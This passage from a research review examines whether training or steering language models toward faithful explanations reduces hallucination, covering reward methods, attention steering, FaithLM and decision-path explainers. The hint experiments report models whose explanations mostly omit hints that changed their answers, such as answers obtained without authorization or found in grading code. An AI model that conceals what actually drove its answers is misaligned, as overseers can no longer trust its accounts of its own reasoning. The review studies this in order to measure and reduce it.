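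The researchers also tested whether an unsupported step could lead to errors on other questions. For cases where the model had answered correctly despite such a step, they had GPT-5.2 write new questions designed to trigger the same mistake. The 1.5B model gave ungrounded answers to 59% of them, and Qwen3-1.7B to 49%. These rates are inflated, because the researchers kept whichever of five questions the model had failed most often. They also didn't test equally tricky questions based on supported steps. But if the effect is real, some of the unsupported steps were faithful reports of how the model had misread the document.

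The 1.5B model improved on two hallucination tests that didn't include the original documents. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 34.6% to 39.7%. Its score on HaluEval, where a model has to identify hallucinated answers, rose from 45.9% to 50.1%, but rewarding only right answers raised it slightly more, to 50.9%.

FaithRL shows that rewarding grounded reasoning can reduce hallucination. It doesn't test whether making explanations more faithful reduces hallucination, because nobody measured whether the new traces were more accurate accounts of what had produced the answers. Nobody measured this for the training that reduced answers about missing images either.

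### Changing explanations without retraining

Researchers can also make explanations more faithful without changing the model's parameters. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) used an attribution method to calculate how much each word of a question had contributed to the answer. While the model wrote its explanation, they increased its attention to those words:

A′ = A + α · R

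Here A is the model's attention to a word, R is the word's contribution on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the change. If α is too large, the text becomes repetitive, so they used roughly the highest value that kept it readable.

They tried this on cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Hints are convenient for such experiments because researchers know which influence the explanation should mention, as *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) points out. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B's explanations mentioned relying on the hint, first when the model was asked for the reasons behind its choice and then when it was asked for the "true reason" and any outside hints.

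| Hint | Asked for its reasons | Asked about hints |
|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained without authorization | 8.6% → 15.9% | 48.3% → 62.3% |
| Answer in the metadata | 3.0% → 10.0% | 7.2% → 13.4% |
| Professor's opinion | 36.1% → 47.7% | 59.4% → 65.6% |
| Answer in grading code | 2.8% → 10.7% | 24.5% → 25.8% |

The guidance helped in every row, but most explanations still omitted the hint when the model was only asked for its reasons. For three of the four hints, a more direct question helped more than the guidance. Alon and colleagues found that Llama credited a Stanford professor in 21.2% of cases but a taxi driver in 2.3%. Guidance raised these rates to 43.8% and 13.0%. Every case involved a hint that had changed the answer, so the results don't show whether guided models also credit hints that had no effect.

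The guidance begins after the model has answered, so a more faithful explanation cannot reduce hallucination in that answer. It could still help a doctor catch an error, such as the false assumption that the heart patient smokes. The guidance could directly reduce hallucination only in the explanation itself, and the researchers did not measure hallucination there.

*FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores an explanation by contradicting it. If the explanation cites a patient's age, for example, the test adds a hint that the patient's age is not a reason for concern. The explanation counts as more faithful if the hint shifts the model's answer. A program then repeatedly revises the explanation and the prompt to raise this score. Across three datasets, the resulting explanations scored higher than those from strong alternative methods and were closer to human reasons.

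However, the score can be misleading because models often follow hints. A contradiction may change an answer by introducing a new influence, even if the original explanation was wrong. Repeated revision could then favour explanations whose contradictions are persuasive. *FaithLM* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, used three classifiers to check that the contradictions opposed the explanations, but this check doesn't rule out the problem.

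### Giving the explainer a record of the decision

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured both the accuracy of explanations and hallucination. Language models explained the moves of other agents in simple games, including one in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. The researchers had programmed the agents' strategies, so they could check an explanation against the real reason for a move, which is rarely possible with a language model's own decisions.

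They first trained a decision tree to imitate the agent. For each move, they gave the explainer the relevant path through the tree, such as a series of checks for unexplored rooms. The path only approximates how the agent decided. For comparison, they gave the explainer either examples of the agent's past moves or no information about the agent's behaviour.

The difference was greatest when a move could fit two strategies. When the agents were exploring rooms before rescuing anyone, GPT-4 identified this strategy in 90% of 20 cases when given the decision path, and in none when given past moves or no information. Without the path, it tended to assume that the agents were prioritizing rescue, which is what a person might expect. Providing the path also greatly reduced hallucinations.

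But more accurate explanations did not always contain fewer hallucinations. When a rescuing agent was pursuing a distant goal, showing GPT-4 the agent's past moves raised the share of explanations that identified its strategy from 25% to 75%. Yet in some settings, explanations based on past moves contained more hallucinations than those written with no information. GPT-4 seems to have been more cautious when it had less information.

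Hallucination rates were also not significantly correlated with how accurately GPT-4 predicted the agent's next action from the explanation. An explanation can invent a detail about one room and still correctly convey that the agent is exploring. In a study with 29 people, explanations based on the decision path helped participants predict the agent's next move, but they could not reliably tell which explanations contained hallucinations. A doctor could learn to predict a model's ratings from its explanations without noticing an invented symptom.

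The decision path can make explanations more faithful and reduce hallucinations because it is both the explainer's source and an approximate record of the decision. An explanation that follows the path will be grounded and, if the tree is accurate, faithful. A chatbot explaining its own answer usually has no such record. The experiment also changed the information the explainer received, so it can't show that greater faithfulness caused the drop in hallucinations.

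### The missing experiment

These are the main results of the experiments that changed training or the way models write explanations:

| Experiment | What changed | Faithfulness | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheah and colleagues | Reward for disclosure | Rose, mainly for familiar edits | No result |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Information given to the reward model | Usually rose | No result |
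| Alon and colleagues | Attention during the explanation | Rose | No result |
| *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* | Reward for supported steps | No result | Fell |
| Zhang and colleagues | Information given to the explainer | Rose | Fell |

None of these experiments tested the intervention claim directly, which would require researchers to train a model for disclosure alone and then measure hallucination on separate tasks. They could start with the reward that Cheah and colleagues used, but keep the record of which edits matter up to date as the model changes. Before measuring hallucination, they would need to confirm that the model also discloses kinds of influence that were not in its training. Otherwise, finding no effect on hallucination might only mean that the training had failed.

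Disclosure training made explanations shorter in the experiment by Cheah and colleagues, and a shorter explanation has less room for invented claims. The comparison model, trained on the same questions without the reward for disclosure, should therefore write explanations about as long as those of the model trained with it. The researchers should also count unsupported claims both per explanation and as a share of all claims.

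The separate tasks should include questions about documents and questions about obscure facts, like the one about a birthday, that the model can decline to answer. Answers and explanations need separate scores, since training might remove made-up claims from the explanations and leave the answers unchanged. If 20% of the comparison model's answers were hallucinated, detecting a drop to 17% would take roughly 2,600 questions per model, and ruling out luck would take several training runs.

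It's hard to predict whether hallucination would fall. Learning to detect what influenced an answer might also help a model detect when nothing in the document supports that answer. But disclosure training barely carried over from one kind of edit to another, so a large effect on hallucination in unrelated tasks seems unlikely with current methods.
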